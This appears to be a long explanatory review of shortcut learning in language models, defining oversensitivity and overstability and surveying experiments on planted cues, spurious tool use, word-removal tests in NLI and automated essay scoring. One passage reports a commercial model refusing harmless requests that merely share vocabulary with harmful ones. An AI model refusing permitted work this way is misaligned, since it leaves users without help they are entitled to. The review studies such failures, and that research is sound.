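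Newer models still learn shortcuts during fine-tuning, despite having far more pre-training than RoBERTa. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) found this in three models that had already been fine-tuned to follow requests (instruction tuning) and were then fine-tuned further on four classification benchmarks, including CivilComments. Jia and Wu found that their models depended more on an answer annotation when it was more reliable in training.

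*Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that current language models rely on links between a sentence's syntax and its subject area. Its evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because outsiders can't check whether these models were trained on the suspect dataset, and the researchers call these results speculative. They did not examine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

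The clearest comparison across sizes again comes from Tülu 3, which has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same supervised data. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental patterns by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and observing how much the responses changed:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to shorter answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introductory sentence.
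- A character's backstory in a mathematics problem led to a particular format for the solution.

Models of all three sizes had learned all three patterns. The smallest model showed them most consistently, but consistency did not decline steadily with size. This comparison varies the number of weights, not the amount of pre-training, so it does not directly test Warstadt and colleagues' result. It does show that a very large model with extensive pre-training can still learn accidental patterns.

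One reason may be that a model can't learn from pre-training what its developers want. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, one of the two rules concerned grammar, and a model might come to favour grammatical features from pre-training on a great deal of text. But it couldn't learn from that text whether the developers of Tülu 3 wanted short answers in Malay. Murray and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data usually demonstrate a behaviour without showing when it shouldn't apply.

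They also found misplaced behaviours in every leading commercial model they tested from late 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. One model, for example, refused harmless requests that shared vocabulary with harmful ones. The developers have not published the training data, so nobody outside the companies can trace these failures to particular artefacts as Murray and colleagues did for Tülu 3.

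### Reinforcement learning

Many developers now follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the model doesn't learn by imitating labelled answers at this stage, it might conceivably be less prone to shortcuts.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with GPT-2. In one task, each prompt began with a rating, and the model earned a reward for continuing the review positively if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and negatively otherwise. The cue was the word "review" before the rating.

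Again, models earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features when the target was more extractable relative to the cue. With the most extractable targets, models handled such prompts well without any counterexamples to the cue in training. They needed counterexamples in 5% of the training prompts when the target was the rating, and in 50% when it was based on counting spaces. Cruz and colleagues used one small model family and one cue at a time, and they discarded runs in which training had failed.

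In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that resembled a label from a web index. When they then added the tag to school mathematics problems, where searching is useless, the share of problems on which the model searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%.

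The reward depended only on the final answer. A model that made a pointless search, ignored the result and solved the problem received the same reward as if it had not searched, so training did not directly discourage such searches.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably a different cue, an instruction to put the answer in special tags, accompanied the factual questions:

| Share of examples with the cue that were factual questions | Extra searches on advanced mathematics (percentage points) | Extra searches on school mathematics (percentage points) |
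|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The sudden drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but its position is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run of 30 steps. Another cue or a longer run might give different results.

Adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable increase in the use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because the model improved steadily at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics. When they moved the programming cues to the factual questions, searches rose by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that a cue's meaning must also fit the tool. Pre-training may already have linked terms like "web index" with searching, which would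 explain this result, but they did not measure extractability. The role of competence is harder to establish because the two tasks also differ in subject, tool and difficulty.

Some evidence points in the other direction. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tracked models during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. It measured reliance on spurious features by the relative loss of accuracy when mathematics problems contained irrelevant additions. For models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, this loss fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps. The measure captures how easily irrelevant material distracts a model, whereas Yang and colleagues planted a specific cue that correlated with success in training. Reinforcement learning could plausibly reduce distraction, because distraction lowers reward, without reducing reliance on a cue that doesn't lower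 it.

Tülu 3's developers released a version after each stage of training, which lets researchers track accidental patterns from one stage to the next. The model went through supervised training, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental patterns from the supervised data at each stage of the 8-billion-weight model. Some became stronger and others weaker, but in general they did not disappear, and the researchers found no way to predict the changes.

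## Oversensitivity and overstability

A model that relies on a cue can be oversensitive to edits. It can also have the opposite fault, overstability, where it keeps its answer even though an edit has changed the correct one. Some researchers call this undersensitivity or excessive invariance.

### Definitions

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, f*(x) the right answer, and x′ the edited input. Then:

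- **Oversensitivity:** f(x′) ≠ f(x), although f*(x′) = f*(x).
- **Overstability:** f(x′) = f(x), although f*(x′) ≠ f*(x).

A model that follows the "not" rule from the invented dataset shows both failures. In the table below, the premise is always "A dog runs through a field", and every edit starts from the hypothesis "The dog is awake", which the model correctly labels as entailment.

| | Right answer stays the same | Right answer changes |
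|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer stays the same** | Correct: "The animal is awake" (entailment, and the model answers "entailment") | Overstability: "The dog is asleep" (contradiction, but the model still answers "entailment") |
| **Model's answer changes** | Oversensitivity: "The dog is not asleep" (entailment, but the model now answers "contradiction") | Correct: "The dog is not awake" (contradiction, and the model answers "contradiction") |

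An auditor who tried only "The animal is awake" and "The dog is not awake" would find nothing wrong with this model.

The definitions don't require the model's first answer to be right. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds that requirement for image classifiers, so both failures always end in a wrong answer. Without it, a model also counts as oversensitive when a harmless edit happens to change its answer from wrong to right, even though this raises its accuracy.

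Some models produce a number, such as a probability or a mark for an essay. Almost any edit moves such a score slightly, so an auditor has to compare the size of the two changes:

error in the change = [f(x′) − f(x)] − [f*(x′) − f*(x)]

If adding a sentence of filler raises a model's mark for an essay from 4 to 5, but the essay deserves a 4 either way, the model is oversensitive by one point. If deleting the essay's evidence lowers the deserved mark from 4 to 2 but the model's mark only from 4 to 3.5, the model is overstable, because its mark fell by only a quarter of the amount it should have. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) applies the same standard to probabilities, which should hardly change when a rewrite preserves the information and should change in proportion when the evidence changes.

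To count oversensitive cases, researchers also need to decide how large a change counts. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used groups of physics problems whose versions differ only in details that do not affect the answer. It counted a group as sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.5 or more in any version, which means the probability fell to 61% of its earlier value or less (for example, from 0.80 to 0.49). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met this threshold in 12 of 35 groups with an irrelevant variable and in 53 of 100 groups where the distracting quantity had matching units. A drop of this size does not always change the model's answer, so these shares are not comparable with shares of changed answers.

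### How the distinction developed

In 2017, Jia and Liang contrasted oversensitivity in image classifiers with overstability in reading-comprehension systems. Researchers had already found that noise invisible to people could change an image classifier's answer. In text, however, changing one word can completely alter the meaning, and Jia and Liang argued that reading-comprehension systems often failed to detect such changes.

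According to one of their paragraphs, Nikola Tesla left for Prague in 1880, and the question was "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" To make a distracting sentence, they changed the name and date in the question, invented an answer and combined them into the statement "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Paid workers corrected the grammar of such sentences and rejected any that conflicted with the right answer.

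Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the passage for each question. When they used the most damaging of up to five sentences, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75 to 36 across 16 systems. With one randomly chosen sentence, four of the systems lost about 32 points on average, compared with 3.4 for people. When one of these four systems went from right to wrong, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The systems were matching words without checking whether the sentence was about the subject of the question.

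Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, developed a direct test of oversensitivity for text. They generated paraphrases by translating sentences into other languages and back, and counted a fault whenever

SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

where SemEq is 1 if the two texts mean the same. They then looked for simple replacement rules that caused many such faults. Doubling the question mark, for instance, made a question-answering model wrong on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Asked "How long is the Rhine?", it answered "1,230 km", but with two question marks it answered "more than 1,050,000".

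Having the same meaning is a stricter condition than having the same right answer. "The animal is awake" means something different from "The dog is awake", but both are entailments in the example above. A definition based on f* therefore covers more edits than one based on meaning, including irrelevant additions.

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue systems for both oversensitivity and overstability. One system gave technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, and they scored its replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in a human reply. Machine-written paraphrases of the user's messages reduced the score from 5.94 to 4.25 out of 100. Negating the main verb, as in changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee", left the score almost unchanged at 6.06, although the original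 reply should no longer have been suitable. The system was apparently oversensitive to paraphrase and overstable to negation, but these average scores do not show how many individual replies changed.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched systematically for overstability. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the text and the model should say so. One passage said that the Spanish had renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of the same answer rose to 99%.

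Welbl and colleagues tried many replacement names in each question and counted a success only if the model's original answer became more probable. They succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had tried to answer and 34.5% of those RoBERTa had. In a manual check of 100 successes, 84 were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none. Counting only such questions would reduce BERT's rate to about 46%. All these rates are worst cases because one success among many attempts was enough, so a random change of name would succeed less often.

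Newer models have the same weakness in programming. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on altered programming tasks. When a different quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") changed what the program should do, only 54% of the generated programs changed accordingly. The models that reasoned before answering reacted less often than their counterparts that did not.

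Attempts to fix one failure can cause the other. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to give the right digit for 87% of the test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made changes within this limit that led human judges to see a different digit. The classifier often ignored these changes, and it agreed with the judges on only 12% of the images edited by hand.

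The guarantee failed because the size of an edit does not reliably show whether it changes the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that always placed inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Counting changed words has the same problem, since adding "not" changes only one word but can reverse the right answer.

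### Ordinary errors and random variation

An ordinary error concerns one input, f(x) ≠ f*(x), while oversensitivity concerns a pair of inputs. A model that answers "neutral" to everything makes many errors but is never oversensitive. A model can also be very oversensitive without any change in its accuracy, for example if editing the inputs turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

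*perturber* (2026) replaced words in test questions with words that people often confuse with them. Around fifty answers changed for every model tested, but the changes largely cancelled out, so the net effect on accuracy was close to zero.

Researchers therefore often report the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the answer changes. It measures stability rather than correctness, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) stresses in its tests of language models that judge whether texts are biased. Two models can have the same flip rate but lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one kind of edit, but Qwen lost 6 percentage points of accuracy and GPT lost 8. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen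 switching more often from one wrong label to another. More switches from wrong to right would also make the loss smaller.

A changed answer after an edit is evidence of oversensitivity only if the edit caused the change. Generative models usually sample each token at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models that were set to always choose the most probable token, and found that outcomes still varied between repeated runs on 0.7% to 2.7% of the items. Rewording the prompts without changing the task had much larger effects. For the smallest model, the typical variation from rewording was about 58 times the variation from repetition.

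Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, show how to separate the two when answers are random. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. Each model answered each question 20 times without this text and twice with each of ten different texts. Let Δ_i be the change in the share of right answers to question i. Over N questions, the instability is

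INS = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Taking absolute values stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also turns chance differences into apparent instability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the added text, and is sampled 20 times in each condition. Each share of correct answers has a variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125, so the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √0.025 = 0.158. The average absolute difference is then about 0.126, so a model unaffected by the added text would appear to shift by about 13 points on this question. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by repeatedly resampling the answers given without the added text, and subtracted it.

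After the correction, GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was unchanged, but its instability was 4.3 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, at 2.4 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points of accuracy from the meaningless text and had an instability of 13.6 points.

Not all oversensitivity comes from dataset artefacts. Random made-up words do not predict any label. Zhang and colleagues also found that different models changed their answers on different questions, with an average correlation between models of zero on MMLU-Pro. If the changes came from cues in the questions, and all the models had learned those cues, many models should have changed their answers on the same questions.

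Variation between training runs is a separate problem for fine-tuned models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated an older experiment on RTE, a small entailment dataset with two labels. In the original experiment, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on examples without nouns scored 47.3% on ordinary test items, but three new runs averaged 62.9%. The original score equals the share of test items labelled "entailment" (131 of 277), so that model probably answered "entailment" every time. A test for oversensitivity has to compare one trained model's answers before and after an edit, but researchers need several trained models to find out whether the fault comes from the data or from an unlucky run.

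### Edits that are hard to classify

The definitions depend on f*, and the type of edit does not always determine how f* changes. Deleting "not" changes the right answer for "The dog is not moving" but leaves it the same for "The dog is not brown". A model that keeps its answer after the deletion is overstable in the first case, and one that changes its answer is oversensitive in the second. Somebody therefore has to check the right answer for every edited input, as the makers of contrast sets do.

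Synonyms cause similar difficulties. A thesaurus may list "sprint" under "run", but a running dog is not necessarily sprinting. If the premise is "A dog runs through a field", changing the hypothesis from "The dog is running" to "The dog is sprinting" turns an entailment into a neutral pair, so a model is right to change its answer to "neutral". Niu and Bansal, who replaced words using a paraphrase database, point out that a paraphrase may be valid in one context and wrong in another.

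Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues had experts judge their replacement rules, and the experts accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 as equivalent for sentiment analysis, but only 8.7 for questions about images. One of the sentiment rules replaced "is" with "was". "Ray Charles was legendary" is as positive as "Ray Charles is legendary", but the same edit could change the right answer to a question about who holds an office.

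*perturber* uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether its edits preserved the meaning, and concludes that no flipped prediction can be explained by an edit that changed the correct answer. This conclusion is too strong, because Llama can make mistakes, and might do so when an edit swaps two easily confused words.

Some deletions leave no right answer at all. If somebody removes "asleep" from "The dog is asleep", the remaining words, "The dog is", neither follow from the premise nor contradict it, and they are not a neutral statement either. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways:

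- Tramèr and colleagues put such inputs in a "garbage class" and excluded them from their definition of overstability.
- Niu and Bansal counted it as a fault if a dialogue system replied as before, since it could at least say that it was unable to help.
- Welbl and colleagues argued that it is unclear what a model should do with unnatural text. They used complete questions instead, and a dataset that allows the answer "no answer".

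The choice affects how serious a result looks. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* found that with 90% of the prompt removed, models still produced a program that passed the original tests in 85% of cases, and treats this as excessive stability. But if the remaining words are enough to guess a familiar task, completing that task may be reasonable. The result for changed quantifiers is better evidence of a fault, because the change gave those prompts a definite new meaning.

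An NLI model has to choose a label even when its input is not a sentence, so its answer to a single damaged input reveals little. But if the model still gives the original labels much more often than chance across a large set of damaged inputs, the remaining words must carry information about those labels.

Researchers disagree about whether adding true but irrelevant sentences, such as the one about Tadakatsu, reveals overstability or oversensitivity. Jia and Liang classed the failure as overstability, and the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* did the same in 2020. Welbl and colleagues, however, listed the added sentences among the meaning-preserving edits that reveal oversensitivity.

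The two descriptions differ because they compare different things. If x is the whole paragraph with its question, adding the sentence changes the system's answer to "Chicago" while the right answer is still "Prague", which is oversensitivity under the definitions used here. Jia and Liang were comparing two sentences within the paragraph, one about Tesla in 1880 and the other about Tadakatsu in 1881. A system that treats both as answers to the question is overstable to the change of name and date. Both descriptions are correct, and word matching explains both.

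### What remains when words are removed

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such habits in current models by removing words from NLI pairs. Without its nouns, the pair "A dog runs through a field" and "The dog is not moving" becomes "A runs through a" and "The is not moving", which still contains the word "not". In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the pairs difficult or impossible to label.

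They measured how much of a model's performance above chance survives:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on the original pairs, s_pert is the score on the damaged pairs, and c is the score from random guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI data, scored 87.8% on the original pairs and 72.8% on the pairs with nouns removed. It kept 100 × (72.8 − 33.3)/(87.8 − 33.3) = 72% of its above-chance performance.

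Damaged text can push large generative models towards one answer, so their scores need correcting. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs, compared with 52% for its most common label on the original pairs. Its scores could still contain information that was missing from its answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated each label's average score over all the pairs and subtracted it from that label's score on each pair before picking the highest-scoring label.

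For example, suppose "entailment" has an average log-probability of −0.2 and "contradiction" has an average of −2.0. On a pair where they score −0.4 and −1.1, the model would answer "entailment". The correction subtracts each label's average, which gives −0.2 and +0.9, so the answer becomes "contradiction". It does not use the gold labels, and it raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

| Model | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
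|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answers directly kept more on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). ANLI's writers had to fool a model, so they had less reason to use obvious cues. The gap is small for Mistral Large 3, but the researchers had no label scores for it and could not correct its bias towards one answer. The RoBERTa model used for ANLI was also larger and trained on more data than the one used for MNLI.

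### Cues or memory

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the generative models did well on damaged MNLI pairs because they had seen the originals in pre-training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pre-training data of an earlier OLMo version and found text from 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, but from only 21% of the premises in MNLI. If having seen the text explained the results, the models should have kept more of their accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI.

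They also compared pairs whose premises they had found with the remaining pairs, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of damage. The difference was statistically significant in seven combinations, compared with about four expected by chance, and was not always in the same direction. The search could find only exact copies, so it could have missed a benchmark stored in another format.

For a stronger test, the researchers built 368 pairs that none of the models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some from MNLI's instructions and examples and others from instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label. The final set has 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 without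 the best-known cues, and 52 from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Among the contradictions, 39% of those in MNLI's style contained a negation word, compared with none of those written without the cues.

| Words left in the text | R on new pairs in MNLI's style | R on new pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

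When nouns were removed, all eight generative models kept more of their performance on MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, the reverse was true for all seven models tested. Cues such as "not", unlike memory, can explain both results, because these words remain when nouns are removed but disappear when only nouns and verbs are kept.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe the second kind of damage as removing function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not"), but it also removes adjectives and other adverbs. On the original MNLI pairs, Qwen3.8-27B kept 34% of its above-chance performance with nouns and verbs alone, and 76% when adjectives and adverbs were also kept. Most of the loss therefore came from removing adjectives and adverbs rather than function words in general. Standard part-of-speech taggers class "not" as an adverb, and removing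 only the adverbs hurt all four open generative models more on MNLI (R of 73–77%) than on ANLI (82–84%). This fits an explanation based on negation, though other adverbs may contribute.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but it was tested on 400 pairs from each dataset and without the correction for answer bias. On the new pairs, it followed the same pattern as the other models, keeping 50% without nouns in MNLI's style and 42% without the cues. Reasoning may reduce the use of cues, but this experiment cannot establish that.

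The new pairs also have limits. Most were labelled by only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were longer than the others, which could account for part of the gap.

A high R does not always indicate a shortcut, either. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance after the researchers removed all the evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably already knew the biomedical facts.

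All eight generative models also labelled 93–98% of the undamaged new pairs without the cues correctly, so they do not need the cues to draw the inference from complete sentences. But in damaged MNLI pairs, the surviving cues often let them give the original label even when the information a reader would need is gone.

Removing all the nouns destroys information, so the experiment is directly relevant to overstability, but it is relevant to oversensitivity only because it shows where the cues are. A model that keeps answering "contradiction" because "not" is still there might also switch to "contradiction" when "The dog is awake" becomes "The dog is not asleep". Testing this requires edits that leave the right answer unchanged, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made no such edits.

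## How a learned correlation makes predictions oversensitive

A correlation in the training data can make a model oversensitive, but only if several other things are also true:

1. In the training data, a cue predicts a label.
2. Fine-tuning gives the cue weight in the model's score for that label.
3. The rest of the input does not cancel that weight.
4. An edit adds, removes or moves the cue but leaves the right answer as it was.
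5. The edit therefore shifts the score, and the answer changes if the shift is large enough for another label to win.

Counting words and labels can establish the first premise, and models tend to give weight to cues they can easily extract. Whether a particular answer flips then depends mostly on the third premise and the size of the shift.

### The argument in log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5. They are convenient here because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. If a model treats a cue as independent of the rest of the text, Bayes' rule gives

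log-odds with the cue = log-odds from the rest of the text + ln [ P(cue | contradiction) / P(cue | entailment) ]

Suppose "not" is nine times as frequent in contradictions as in entailments, so that its presence adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the model's log-odds of contradiction. The premise is again "A dog runs through a field". For the hypothesis "The dog is awake", the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.30, which is −0.85 in log-odds. Changing the hypothesis to "The dog is not asleep" leaves it an entailment. But if the other words contribute as much as before, the log-odds rise to −0.85 + 2.20 = 1.35, a probability of 0.79, and the model now predicts contradiction.

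This calculation ignores how the absence of "not" affected the prediction before the edit. For a rare cue, that effect is small. If "not" appears in 9% of contradictions and 1% of entailments, its absence lowers the log-odds by only 0.08. If it appears in 90% and 10%, the ratio is still nine, but its absence lowers the log-odds by 2.2. Adding the word then raises the log-odds by 4.4, which changes a probability of 0.30 to 0.97.

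The same edit often leaves the answer unchanged:

| Situation | Probability of contradiction before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.30 | 0.79 | Flips |
| The rest of the text points strongly to entailment | 0.05 | 0.32 | Stays |
| The model already answers "contradiction" | 0.60 | 0.93 | Stays |
| The model gives the cue a third of the weight | 0.30 | 0.47 | Stays |
| The model reads "not asleep" as "awake" | 0.30 | 0.30 | Stays |

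A cue that adds ln 9 to the log-odds of "contradiction" can flip the answer to that label only if the model already gave it a probability above 0.10. Weak cues therefore mostly affect examples the model was unsure about. In the last row, the model has learned how the two words combine, which amounts to an extra weight of about −2.2 whenever "not" precedes "asleep".

A trained model's weight for a cue may differ from the logarithm of the ratio in the data. If a cue never appears with the wrong label, the ratio is infinite, and increasing the weight always reduces the training loss slightly.

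### A planted annotation

Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 five-option questions from CommonsenseQA. They marked every correct option "(Reward: 5)" and every wrong option "(Reward: 0)", so the annotations were a perfectly reliable cue to the answer. At test time, they either removed the annotations or moved "(Reward: 5)" to a random wrong option, and changed nothing else.

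They also trained separate models with other words in place of "Reward", including "Florp", which they made up. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model chose the marked wrong option. Each figure is based on 300 questions, except Qwen3's in the last row, which is based on 500.

| Annotation word | Qwen3 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Score | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
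| Temperature | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Florp | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| None in training, Reward in the test | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

On questions without annotations, the annotated models averaged 78% accuracy for Qwen3 and Gemma and 72% for Llama. With a misleading annotation, their accuracy was close to zero.

Since "Florp" worked as well as "Reward", a model doesn't need to understand that a reward marks a good answer. But the word mattered when the researchers changed it after training. A Qwen3 model trained with "Reward" followed "points" on 96% of questions, "Florp" on 81%, "Temperature" on 55% and "Cost" on 23%. It also followed formats it had never seen in fine-tuning, such as a star rating (91%) or "(Quality: High)" (80%), so it had learned something broader than one string of characters. The ranking of the words differed between models and prompt templates, so Jia and Wu draw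 no general conclusion about meaning.

The models' scores for each answer help explain why the marks affected them even on questions they could otherwise get right. On 294 questions, the researchers subtracted the correct letter's score from the marked wrong letter's score. The difference is roughly the log-odds between the two answers, and it is negative when the correct answer scores higher.

| Position of the high annotation | Qwen3 | Gemma |
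|---|---|---|
| No annotations | −13.4 | −11.6 |
| On the correct option | −23.7 | −20.2 |
| On the wrong option | +22.9 | +18.6 |

If the annotation simply added to the model's reading of the question, the midpoint of the last two values would equal the first value. For Qwen3, the midpoint is −0.4 instead of −13.4, and for Gemma it is −0.8 instead of −11.6. So once an annotation singled out one of these two options, the question contributed almost nothing, on average, to the choice between them. These averages come from one training run per model.

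Qwen3 and Llama still had the knowledge to answer most questions. When every option was marked "(Reward: 5)", so that the annotation favoured none of them, the two models answered 80% and 74% correctly, although Gemma answered only 37% correctly. Other context could also override the cue. When the right option was tagged "(Correct answer)" and another option had the high reward, Qwen3 chose the high-reward option on only 13.8% of questions. However, an instruction to ignore the annotation corrected only five of Qwen3's 300 answers.

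### How reliable the annotation has to be

Jia and Wu then varied the probability p that the annotation marked the correct option, while keeping every training answer correct. With four options, the annotation multiplies the odds of the marked option against any one of the others by

3p / (1 − p)

The factor is 3 at p = 0.5, 27 at p = 0.9 and 57 at p = 0.95, and it grows without bound as p approaches 1. A model that weighs the evidence sensibly should therefore follow the cue much more as p gets close to 1.

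The results roughly fit this. On school science questions, Qwen3 followed a misleading annotation on 5.3% of items after training at p = 0.5 and on 94.6% after training at p = 1. On mathematics questions, the models were about halfway to complete reliance when p was between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers changed only the annotation's reliability within each series, so these experiments are good evidence that the training correlation caused the reliance.

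A training mixture in which only 61 of 6,000 questions carried annotations was enough to make the models oversensitive to them. When a test question carried a misleading annotation, Qwen3's accuracy was 50%, compared with 67% for a model trained without annotations, and Gemma's was 48%, compared with 82%. These comparisons used test sets of different sizes.

The cue also damaged ordinary performance on the mathematics questions, where accuracy without annotations fell from 81–87% at p = 0.5 to 32–41% at p = 1. A plain accuracy test would therefore have revealed a problem on these questions, but not on CommonsenseQA. Jia and Wu do not know why the tasks differ, because the prompts and training settings were also different.

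The most important limit is that the tendency may predate the annotated training. Jia and Wu fine-tuned another Qwen3 model only on general instructions, without any annotations, and it still followed the misleading reward on 59.7% of questions. Qwen3 may already have treated "(Reward: 5)" as a hint. If so, fine-tuning on plain questions would have suppressed the tendency, while fine-tuning on annotated ones would have preserved and strengthened it. Recording the original models' answers could settle this, but Jia and Wu did not do so. The success of "Florp" doesn't settle it either, because a 5 among zeros stands out whatever word precedes it. The low rate at p = 0.5 is better evidence that the tendency was learned during fine-tuning, since those models saw the same kind of annotation and mostly did not follow it.

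The annotations were also artificial, and Jia and Wu did not measure how often real training data contain anything like them. Many of the additional tests used a single training run.

### Three added words in a school essay

Natural cues are less reliable than planted ones, and their effects are harder to trace. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) studied three essay scorers on 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP prompts. The scorers were a model that used BERT; SkipFlow, a network designed to follow an essay's coherence; and a memory network, which compares an essay with stored examples of each grade. A program searched the vocabulary for short sequences of words that raised or lowered a scorer's marks the most.

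Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one prompt raised SkipFlow's mark for every essay, by half the scale on average. Essays on some of the prompts run to about 350 words, so three words are less than 1% of such an essay.

To see what the scorers were responding to, Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides a mark among the words of the essay. If F is the scorer, x the essay's numerical representation and b a blank input of zeros, the contribution of component i is

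(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

The calculation moves gradually from the blank input to the essay (α goes from 0 to 1) and adds up how sensitive the mark is to each component along the way. The contributions sum to F(x) − F(b). The added words contributed about three times as much as words in a normal essay, so the large changes came at least partly from the words themselves.

The same scorers were overstable when the researchers rearranged essays. Shuffling the sentences changed the marks by 10% for SkipFlow, 3% for the BERT scorer and 2% for the memory network, and nearly half of the changed marks went up. Shuffling the words had a similar effect. The BERT scorer also kept at least 95% of its agreement with human marks after the researchers deleted the 25% of words that contributed least.

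Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers work like a bag of words, which means that they ignore word order. In the simplest version, the mark is a sum of word weights:

mark = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n

Here b is a constant. Shuffling leaves this sum unchanged, which makes the scorer overstable. A word with a large weight adds the same amount in every essay regardless of context, which makes the scorer oversensitive. Both faults therefore follow if the third premise holds for nearly every word. The real scorers are more complicated than this sum, but they behaved much like it under shuffling.

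Two professional raters compared altered essays with the originals, using 50 samples from each kind of test. They agreed that shuffled essays and those with deleted words deserved lower marks, and that those with added words deserved slightly lower marks. A large increase in marks is therefore a clear error, but a small decrease might be correct.

### Weak points in the essay study

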